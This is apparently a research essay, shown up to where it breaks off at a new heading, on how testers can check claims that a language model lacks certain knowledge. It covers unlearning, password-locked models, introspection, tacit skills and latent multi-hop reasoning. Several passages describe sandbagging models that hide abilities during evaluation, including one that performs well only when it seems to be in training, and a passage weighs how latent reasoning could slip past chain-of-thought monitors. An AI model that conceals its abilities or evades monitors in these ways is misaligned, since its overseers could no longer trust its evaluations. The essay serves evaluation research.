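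*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) made a model unlearn a subject, such as Korean or multiplication and division, and then trained a new network, starting from random parameters, to imitate that model's outputs. The new network relearned the subject much more slowly than the unlearned model did. This makes sense because the new network never contained the old parameters, and it could not pick up knowledge that had no effect on the outputs. The case that the knowledge is absent then rests partly on how the developer made the model, and less on how the model answers testers' questions.

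### Abilities planted behind a password

Researchers test elicitation on planted abilities by building model organisms, which are models with a known hidden property. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to perform like a much weaker model when it didn't. Because the models did well with the password, the researchers knew they had the ability. They could then try to recover it without the password and see how close they came to the performance with it.

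They found that one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as coding or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one easily recognisable group of problems also unlocked the ability to solve others, and sometimes abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password.

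Poor demonstrations were much less effective. When many of the answers were wrong, or in a style that the model couldn't imitate well, performance stayed below the level that the password unlocked, however many demonstrations the researchers used. The same was true when the task was to explain a mistake in code, even with good demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one. It often recovered most of the ability, provided that the model's first attempts were good enough, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

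*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that leave the parameters unchanged, using password-locked models and a second kind of model organism designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds, but activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the network's activations, did not. When the task was writing code, only fine-tuning worked on the harder models. Testers who relied on prompting would have missed those models' ability to code.

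Both of these studies hid skills. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) hid facts and looked for them without any retraining. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying knowledge of it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, one followed a coded instruction in its prompt, and one answered as if it knew the user's gender. They then told a smaller language model, the auditor, what kind of secret to look for, gave it the results of one technique, and had it try to guess the secret.

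The best technique was to write the first few words of the model's reply, as if it had begun to reveal the secret, and let the model finish. Getting the model to write the user's next message instead of its own worked for similar reasons. With these techniques, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and on the user's gender, though guessing would be right about gender half the time. Techniques that read the activations helped less, partly because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret.

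Every technique largely failed to elicit the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and results improved notably when the researchers asked for it in another language. An auditor who hadn't thought to change the language might have tried every other technique and concluded that there was no secret word.

### An audit with two underperforming models

In these experiments, the researchers knew that the models were hiding something, which real testers don't know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, made the test harder by including honest models. After a trial game with simpler models, one team prepared two underperforming models and three honest ones for the final game. The other team had to work out which were sandbagging, meaning concealing an ability during a test. A model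 named Cedar underperformed on almost everything, and one named Oak only on hacking challenges. Some of the models also had harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the testers.

In the first phase, the testers had 160 hours and could read transcripts, change prompts and examine activations, but couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that Cedar was the only one fit for release. One of the honest models was a copy of a weak model that the testers already had for comparison, with added layers that did nothing. They put the chance that this copy was sandbagging at 95%.

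In the second phase, the testers had 80 hours and could train the models. They trained each model repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task correctly, except for the padded copy, which they had no time to train. Cedar's performance rose sharply on many tasks, and the testers changed their minds about it. They also cleared one of the honest models. But they ran out of time before training Oak on a hacking challenge, and they lowered their suspicion of it. They finished with correct judgments on two of the five models.

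After the game, Taylor and colleagues ran the missing experiment on Oak, and a single demonstration of a hacking challenge raised its score by about 35 percentage points. One correct example of the right task was therefore enough to restore full performance in both underperforming models.

The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point improvement from training can't have come from removing sandbagging. The same training also raised an honest model's score on a set of hard science questions by 10 points. The clearest case of teaching was noughts and crosses. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration, and most of the models rose to nearly 100%. A held-out test would have needed an opponent that played differently.

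Improvement in an honest model is less of a problem for a restriction claim than it was for these testers, who had to decide whether a model was underperforming on purpose. Someone who wants to know whether an ability is present doesn't need to know why it failed to appear. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers concentrate on eliciting full performance, which seems easier than detecting sandbagging. The evaluator still has to determine whether training recovered an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

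Training on other tasks was unreliable. It helped with Cedar, whose score on the hacking challenges rose by 17 points after training on a science question, but had almost no effect on Oak. This seems to conflict with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that training on one group of problems also recovers performance on others. The likely explanation is that their models and Cedar held back on everything the researchers trained them on, while Oak held back on only one kind of task and had nothing to unlearn on the rest. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked on some earlier model organisms, didn't raise the score of either underperforming model. Testers who suspect that a model conceals what it knows about pathogens therefore can't rely on demonstrations from ordinary chemistry. They need demonstrations about pathogens, which they may be especially reluctant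 to write.

### From planted abilities to natural ones

Experiments with model organisms have so far measured detection probability only roughly. Single-demonstration training worked on both underperforming models in the final game, but that result is compatible with a method that misses up to 78% of such models. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of testers are too few to estimate a rate.

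More model organisms would narrow that range, but only for abilities hidden in the same way. Results depend heavily on how the ability is planted. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. This left such a strong trace of the secret in the activations that techniques for reading activations looked unrealistically effective at recovering the secret word. Deeb and Roger had the opposite problem with invented birthdays, which their model had learned by fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. If they had tested only planted facts, they would have thought those two unlearning methods were far better than they are.

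A password-locked model has a fully working ability and a learned rule for when not to use it. A single training example can be enough to restore the ability because training only has to weaken the rule. Many of the Wikipedia facts that large models store but fail to recall aren't blocked by such a rule; the question just doesn't trigger retrieval. Training on other facts might improve recall in general, or it might not help with a fact that appeared in one document, and these experiments don't test which.

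A model that underperforms for reasons of its own could be even harder to train to answer. Taylor and colleagues describe a model that does well whenever it seems to be in training, so that the training has nothing to correct, and keeps underperforming elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it could avoid producing the good answers that would be rewarded. Such a model might also be easier to catch, since it may have to work out when to hold back, and testers could read that reasoning if it appears in the chain of thought. We can learn little from the experiments about either possibility, because researchers trained the behaviour directly into their models, which made such reasoning unnecessary.

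Testers who need a number can follow the rule Kery used for snakes and assume the case that is hardest to detect. They would plant facts in several ways, including early in training and in only a few documents, run the same procedure on all of them, and use the lowest detection rate.

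## Skills a model uses but cannot describe

Testers can plant a fact, ask about it or train a model to state it because somebody can put the fact into words. Much of what people know is hard to put into words. A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how, and a beginner who memorises the explanation will still fall off. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described this as the difference between knowing how and knowing that. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we know more than we can tell, and called the cyclist's kind of knowledge tacit.

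Tacit knowledge counts against a restriction claim as much as stated knowledge does. Suppose the invented engineering system can't state any facts about attention or memory, but reliably arranges the buttons on a control panel so that operators seldom press the wrong one. It may have learned a good deal about what people notice and which mistakes they make, even if no direct question about psychology reveals it.

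### Rules that people apply but can't state

In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber introduced a way to study tacit knowledge in the laboratory. *Implicit learning*, a review of the research that followed, describes the procedure. Participants first study strings of letters without being told that the strings follow rules. These rules, called an artificial grammar, determine which letters can occur and which can come next. Participants then sort new strings by whether they fit the grammar. They do better than chance but have trouble explaining their choices.

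How much participants can explain depends on how researchers ask. In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) asked participants to describe the rules freely. The rules they gave could not account for how well they had sorted the strings, but their judgments of isolated parts of strings could. The open question had missed knowledge that could be elicited by asking about many small parts.

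The participants may also have learned something simpler than the grammar. In *Synthetic grammar learning*, people's explicit knowledge of which pairs of letters were allowed seemed enough to explain their performance on a standard test. When the researchers put allowed pairs in forbidden places, people judged the strings very badly, though still better than chance. So good performance on a task shows some useful knowledge, but it may not be the knowledge the testers meant to measure.

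### How a model adds 36 and 59

The clearest case in a language model is addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. Single neurons usually serve several unrelated functions, which makes them hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate much of the model's computation using "features", units that are seldom active and often correspond to something a person can recognise. They then traced which features influenced which others leading to the answer.

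Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for a sum near 92. The other pathway works out the last digit exactly. It uses a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model gets the right answer without carrying a digit.

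When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, so the model hadn't switched to the school method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each ability. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever parameter changes produced correct sums, and nothing in this process makes its explanation match its method.

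If a developer filtered every explanation of arithmetic out of the training data but left the invoices and timetables, the resulting model might be able to add but unable to explain how addition works.

The model also uses this skill when nobody has asked it to do arithmetic. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its volume number, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A tester who gave the model only sums would miss this use of the skill.

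Other models add in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that they add by a method resembling the movement of a clock hand. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that probes could read the carried digit from the activations of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. But when Dalton changed the activations to flip the carry, the answer rarely changed as the school method predicts. One technique produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs at an early stage of fine-tuning and 12.5% at the last stage, and another never did. Dalton says the results can't show whether the model doesn't use the carry or uses it in a form that these techniques missed.

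The school method of addition matters more when a model writes out its working. Dalton gave two earlier versions of Olmo the working written by the final version, and both answered more accurately than they did with working from either earlier version. So a model's description of a method can be a useful set of instructions even if it is wrong about how the model adds without writing out its working.

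### What models can report about themselves

One wrong explanation of a sum could be an isolated failure, so researchers have tested models' self-reports more systematically. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open models on some runs but not others, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the two models that Ferrara checked most carefully, the information was there to report, since a linear probe detected the change in 75% and 95.8% of cases. A model fine-tuned to report such changes answered all 200 test trials correctly.

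The result of elicitation depends heavily on the test. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 3 32B read nine short sentences, altered its processing of one, and asked it which. Early in pre-training, a probe picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. By the time the developers released the base model, its answers were right 89.6% of the time. That was for a strong change made in the first layer. When the researchers made the change six layers later, accuracy was 37.7%, so testers who tried only that layer would have badly underestimated the model.

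Even correct reports may not come from a model examining its own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four open models often reported tampering on these trials too. They seemed to notice that something was odd rather than detect a change to their activations. By contrast, *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, and they predicted it better than other models trained on the same data.

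For a restriction claim, how often a self-report reveals a skill the model has matters more than whether any of this counts as introspection. A model's reply that it doesn't know something may be weak evidence about what it has learned. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model of 318 million parameters on Classical Chinese alone, with no later training in how to express doubt. As training went on, the model became worse at predicting text about invented historical events relative to real ones, and the ratio of its perplexity on the two rose from 1.21 to 1.50. Over the same period, it expressed uncertainty in about 2% to 8% of its answers to unfamiliar questions, with no upward trend.

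The rise comes from a small study with one training run and only three prompts of each kind. A larger comparison, with 92 prompts of each kind, found a ratio of 2.39, but familiar wording could explain part of that. One phrase from a real event appears 40 times in the training text, while none of the phrases the researchers checked from invented events appear there.

The model also expressed uncertainty more often on familiar kinds of questions (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to classical texts in which ministers politely profess ignorance before giving a detailed answer, though they treat the difference as only suggestive. If they are right, the model had learned to use "I do not know" as a polite opening.

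### When a model can describe what it learned

Models sometimes describe behaviour that they were never trained to describe, as Betley and colleagues argued in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau show how such an ability can develop. They fine-tuned open models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Each character's preferences were random weights on five attributes like noise and price. The training data contained the choices but not the weights.

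The researchers inferred the weights a model was using from its choices and, in separate conversations, asked it to state them. A 32-billion-parameter model learned to make the choices well before it could describe the weights behind them. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but the weights it stated had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the ones it was using. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to state the weights.

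Atkinson and colleagues think that a model can describe its preferences only if it stores them early enough in the network for its existing verbalization mechanisms to use them. A 14-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way made good choices but couldn't describe them accurately. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its descriptions became much more accurate. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to state preference weights opposite to the ones they used.

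At the earlier point, the 32-billion-parameter model was already choosing much as the characters would, but a tester who relied on its statements would have concluded that it had learned very little about them.

### Chess ideas without names

Atkinson and colleagues could ask about noise and price because those attributes have names. A model may also learn something that people have never named. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

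They represented a concept as a vector *v* in the space of the network's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with a worse one that it had considered. For plans that make use of a concept, they looked for the *v* with the smallest total size of its entries, ‖*v*‖₁, such that

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

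Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations at step *t* of AlphaZero's preferred line and the worse one. The concept must be at least as present in the preferred line as in the worse one at every step. Keeping *v* small removes anything the comparison doesn't need. No one has to specify the concept beforehand.

This produced many candidates. The researchers discarded 97.6% of them by keeping only those they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't already know them. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because the vectors fitted positions in human games about as well as those in AlphaZero's own games, or better.

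Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, with no names or explanations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
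| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The study had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the later puzzles may have differed in difficulty, or that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair.

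The puzzles also show why these ideas are hard to name. In one of them, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pushed pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could give up the queen three moves later and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Another puzzle for the same concept involves quite different pieces and plans, and Schut and colleagues admit that the connection between the two may not be clear. They point out that describing a new concept in words will always make it resemble old ones, because the words already refer to old ideas.

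### Looking inside without knowing what to look for

Training a probe requires examples that people have already sorted by whether they have a property. This works well for familiar ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network. But people can't sort examples by a property nobody has noticed, so they can't train a probe to find it.

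Low probe accuracy on familiar concepts is also hard to interpret. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes identified concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may have discarded these concepts, or combined them into something that human labels describe poorly. The engineering system might likewise combine reach, glare and habit into one quantity that predicts operators' mistakes but matches no term in psychology. Probes for attention or memory might then find very little.

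The researchers in the addition study avoid this problem at first by extracting features without labels. But the list is incomplete, even with 30 million features. The second network doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the researchers can't interpret the difference. It also doesn't explain why the model's attention layers, which move information between words, attend where they do. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

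They also looked for signs that the model plans its rhymes, and found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned using something the list of features left out. Failing to find a feature is therefore another null result, and doesn't establish that the model didn't plan.

Someone still has to work out what each feature means. The feature for 6 plus 9, for example, is active in a table of astronomical measurements, at a point where the next number should end in 5. A person who saw only that table would be unlikely to guess that the feature adds 6 and 9. Likewise, in the engineering system, someone might label a feature "door closer settings" when it tracks how long people will wait for a door. A search of the labels for anything psychological would then miss it.

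### Testing the skill instead of the description

To find out whether a model has a skill, testers should set tasks that need it. Atkinson and colleagues' approach would suit the engineering system. Testers could show it hundreds of pairs of control panels that meet the same technical standards but differ in how many mistakes people make when using them, and ask which panel it would build. If it consistently chooses the panels that lead to fewer mistakes, it has learned something about people, regardless of how it answers questions about psychology.

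The system might just prefer layouts that resemble those in its manuals. Testers can check this as the grammar researchers did, with cases where the simpler explanation predicts a different result, such as conventional panels that people misuse and odd ones that people use well. They should also set tasks where the skill is useful but isn't the subject, as with addition in the journal citation. As a positive control, they can run the same tasks on a system known to have the skill.

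A model can still fail such a task even if it has the skill. Most tasks need several abilities, so a system that represents exactly what operators overlook will choose badly if it can't read the drawings. It might also hold back deliberately, as some of the planted models did. And experts might well have marked AlphaZero's bishop move wrong if they had judged it by the usual principles of chess.

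Performance tests are weakest for skills that nobody has thought to test. Schut and colleagues partly addressed this problem by selecting chess positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. Testers could similarly run a model and an earlier checkpoint on a large and varied set of tasks, then study the cases where they behave differently. They wouldn't need to know beforehand which skills had changed, but they would miss any skill that both versions had already learned.

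## Conclusions a model can assemble from facts learned separately

Testers could find every fact and skill in a model and still miss the conclusions that follow from them. Suppose the training data of the invented engineering system includes one file listing the height of the emergency stop button on each factory press, and another recording how quickly operators stopped each press in safety drills. The Mark 3's button is at waist height, and operators stopped that press fastest. The developer's filter kept both files because neither looks like psychology. Together they are evidence that people reach a stop button fastest when it is at waist height, a conclusion that neither file contains.

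Researchers study this kind of inference with two-hop questions, which take two facts to answer. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first hop goes from the song to its singer, Stevie Wonder, and the second goes from him to his mother, Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but isn't named in the question. In the factory example, the bridge entity is the Mark 3. A model that writes down the singer's name first only has to answer two easy questions. In latent composition, the model combines the facts inside the network without writing out the bridge entity.

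Testing each fact alone reveals little about whether a model can combine them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models that correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of questions that required combining two of those facts. A model can also fail to state a fact and still answer a question that depends on it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, give the example of a model that cannot state Tom Cruise's nationality after unlearning but can still name the continent his country is in.

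### A million conclusions from 10,000 facts

Suppose a domain contains 10,000 facts and each one leads to ten others. For example, a fact about who sang a song leads to facts about the singer's mother, birthplace and first record. That gives 100,000 two-step conclusions (10,000 × 10) and 1,000,000 three-step ones (10,000 × 10 × 10). Testers who ask about all 10,000 facts haven't tested any of these conclusions.

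Most of the conclusions will be trivial, but the others are hard to find by sampling. If testers ask about 300 random three-step conclusions and the model gets them all wrong, then by the rule of three it could still reach up to about 1% of the million, or 10,000. If only ten of the million are dangerous, testers need to ask about roughly 260,000 to have a 95% chance of including even one. The model might then fail on that one because of how the question is worded.

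### Inferences from scattered documents

Two early experiments showed that models can draw conclusions that no single training document states. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, with no examples of the chatbots' replies. One document might describe a chatbot called Pangolin as answering in German, and another might name the company that made Pangolin. A model could then reply in German to a prompt that mentioned only the company's assistant. This worked only if the training data expressed the facts in many wordings.

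In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between known cities and a city labelled only with a code number. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. This kind of inference was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns. But the result means a developer could delete every sentence stating a fact and still leave enough evidence for a model to infer it.

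### Following the bridge through the network

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't show how the model reached it, so Yang and colleagues looked for the two hops inside three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 prompts. They first measured how strongly the activations pointed to the bridge entity, which links the two hops. Changing "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" should strengthen the signal for Stevie Wonder, and such changes did so about 70% of the time. They then strengthened the signal artificially and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when the prompt named Stevie Wonder. It did in about 60% of cases.

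Both effects appeared together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The rate varied widely between types of question, and for up to 23% of the 52 types it exceeded 80%. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

Models can also get two-hop questions right without using the bridge entity. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could answer "the United States" simply because Johansson is American. In follow-up work, several of the same researchers removed questions that allowed such shortcuts and counted only those where the model knew both facts. The best models still answered about 80% correctly when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Testers who used only questions with years would have concluded that these models could hardly combine facts.

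### Facts that never appeared together

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts to rule out shortcuts completely. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 wordings of each question and answer. The training also included worked examples of two-hop questions about other characters. The models learned the individual facts and did well on new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

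Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this by controlling where a model stores each fact. A transformer processes text through its layers in a fixed order, so if it stores the first fact in a later layer than the second, it identifies Hay too late to look up where Hay was born. The researchers forced one model to store the facts in the right order, but it still failed. They suspect that the network learns "Hay" in two roles, as an answer to produce and as a name to look up, and that the representation suited to one role doesn't work in the other.

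With small changes to the experiment, Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions immediately, either when the two facts had always appeared in the same training document or when the prompt supplied them among ten unrelated pairs. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, for example, it could sometimes name Scala's creator when the question mentioned only the person. Across 17 sets of such facts, it could recall more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. So it combined the facts in perhaps three out of ten cases where it could recall both.

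This result conflicts with the conclusion Karmim and colleagues drew from their small models. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy, and trained models on all of them. For one group of people, they added text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. With the best mixture of training text, their main model correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about that group. Its accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2% with all nine mixtures they tried. They concluded that a model can combine facts about a person only if that person appeared in such combined text during pre-training, but the fictional Scala enthusiast never had.

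*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two studies. It found that models generalise reliably when the second hop stays within the training distribution and fail when it doesn't, even if they know both facts. Scala's creator is well known, and pre-training text probably linked that fact to many others, whereas Hay's birthplace and the excluded people's birthdays had never served as a second step. If this explanation is right, testers should worry most about chains that lead from an obscure fact to a well-known one.

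### What stronger models can do

Tests from around January 2026 used real facts chosen to make memorised answers and lucky guesses unlikely. A typical two-hop question asked who won a Nobel Prize in the year found by adding an element's atomic number to 1900. Without written reasoning, GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60% and 34%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised its scores. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

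OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since gone well beyond this. One test asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave Belgrade's airport its name. Longer versions of the question replaced "Belgrade" with a description, such as the national capital farthest down the Danube, and then described the Danube as well. The table shows how often two OpenAI models were right when they had to answer immediately, over 20 or 50 attempts per question:

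| The question starts from | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 30% | 100% |
| The Danube | 0% | 70% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 4% | 62% |
| Albert Einstein's birthplace | 0% | 20% |

Astra's network is looped, meaning it runs some layers more than once. Looping could help because a model that has found the bridge entity in a late layer gets another chance to look up the next fact in an early one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes looping as a remedy for two-hop failures. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Astra's greater general intelligence.

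*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (CoT stands for chain of thought) reports even more hops. It used the test suite from Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which includes a multi-hop lookup task. GPT-5.5 had scored 63% on this task, and Astra scored 100%, including at ten hops. If the task supplies its facts in the prompt, as the word "lookup" suggests, this shows that Astra can follow a long chain but not that it can recall every link. Supplying the facts makes a big difference. In the January tests, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly when the prompt contained tables of the facts and repeated the problem.

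These results refute the general claim that language models can't combine facts without writing out the steps. The newer tests use facts that strong models know well, so they don't refute the finding about invented facts learned in separate documents. A model that learned a fact about a pathogen from a single page may still be unable to use it as an intermediate step without written reasoning.

### Indirect questions after unlearning

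Unlearning can be used to test whether indirect questions reveal more than direct ones. Qian and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to three open models, then asked about the removed facts directly and through multi-hop questions. For example, to test whether a model still knew that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they asked on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France.

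Some of the questions go beyond simple chains and require the model either to eliminate every possibility but one or to reason backwards from a consequence that is false. Results differed greatly between question types. One method reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 64% on chains but by only 28% on backward questions. Another reduced the accuracy of Qwen3 14B by 80% on direct questions but didn't reduce it at all on backward ones.

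The researchers then tried three ways of recovering facts that the models seemed to have forgotten, none of which supplied new information. For five of the six unlearning methods, the share recovered was higher with multi-hop questions than with direct ones in 38 of 45 comparisons. The averages for those five methods across the three models are:

| Way of recovering the facts | Direct questions | Multi-hop questions |
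|---|---|---|
| Sampling replies instead of taking the likeliest one | 37.8% | 44.3% |
| Storing the parameters less precisely | 54.4% | 58.5% |
| Repeating the key words of the question | 32.6% | 37.7% |

The average difference is about five percentage points, so indirect questions are a useful addition to direct ones but not a much better test. They sometimes did worse. With the sixth method, which changes what the model's attention layers focus on, direct questions recovered more in five of nine comparisons and multi-hop questions in two.

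Guessing may also account for some of the difference. There are far fewer continents than countries, so a model that samples its replies is more likely to name the right continent by chance.

### The objection that models usually fail

A defender of a restriction claim could reply that latent composition is still too unreliable to matter. If a model can't combine two facts from separate documents, or does so only one time in five, it will mostly fail to reach the dangerous conclusions.

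This argument is good for some purposes. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions to find out whether people can supervise AI systems by reading their chains of thought. If a model has to write down each step of a harmful plan, a monitor could catch it. Astra's results weaken this argument, but four or five hops between well-known facts are still far fewer than most plans would need.

A restriction claim, however, covers what a model can work out when it writes down the steps, and writing them down removes most of the difficulty. The four models that failed on invented facts did well once they could name the bridge entity before answering. In the January tests, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more than 95% of the four-hop questions correctly with reasoning, although no model did much better than chance without it. A person can also ask for the first fact, then use the answer to ask for the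 second.

A model that combines facts unreliably can still reach many conclusions. If it could reach only 1% of the 100,000 two-step conclusions in the earlier example, that would be 1,000 conclusions nobody had tested, any one of which could refute the claim that the model lacks knowledge.

A further problem with the argument from unreliability is that a failed two-hop test is another null result and does not measure what the model can do. Scores on these questions change with details unrelated to the facts. When the January tests added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, two-hop accuracy rose from 46% to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 17% to 31% for Opus 4. On questions that asked for the sum of two facts, with no worked examples in the prompt, repeating the question five times raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 64.7% to 84.7%.

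Predictions based on such failures have also proved wrong. In January 2023, a researcher who expected models to keep struggling with composition proposed a test for 2026: add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without written reasoning. Opus 4.5 answered correctly all 128 times it was asked.

If a model that knows two facts combines them only 20% of the time, failing one two-hop question lowers the probability that it knows both from 50% to only 44%.

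### Choosing which combinations to test

Since nobody can test a million conclusions, testers have to choose. The following procedure puts the most informative combinations first:

1. Start from the conclusions that would refute the claim, and work backwards to the pairs or triples of facts that imply them. For the engineering system, testers could begin with "people reach a waist-height button fastest" and look for records of human performance that mention the same machines as the design files.
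2. Ask about each fact separately, and give priority to chains in which the model can state every fact. Keep the other chains on the list, because a failure to state a fact is a null result too.
3. Try the easiest chains first, since one genuine success is enough. These are likely to be chains with a country or another prominent name as the bridge entity, with facts that appear in the same document, or with a second fact that is common knowledge.
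4. Write each question in several forms, including elimination and backward reasoning, without naming the bridge entity. Qian and colleagues had a language model split each question back into single facts, to confirm that it needed all of them, and had another check that it had only one right answer.
5. Check for shortcuts by changing the start of the chain. If a model gives the same answer for the singer of "Thriller" as for the singer of "Superstition", it isn't using the song.
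6. Run every question with an immediate answer, with filler text or repetition, and with written reasoning.
7. As a positive control, run harmless chains of the same kind, built from facts that the model certainly knows.

Testers can use any remaining budget to test a random sample of other chains, spread over many bridge entities. If the engineering system can't recall anything about the Mark 3 from its model number, all questions that depend on the Mark 3 will fail together.

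## Knowledge a model can work out with more reasoning, tools or search

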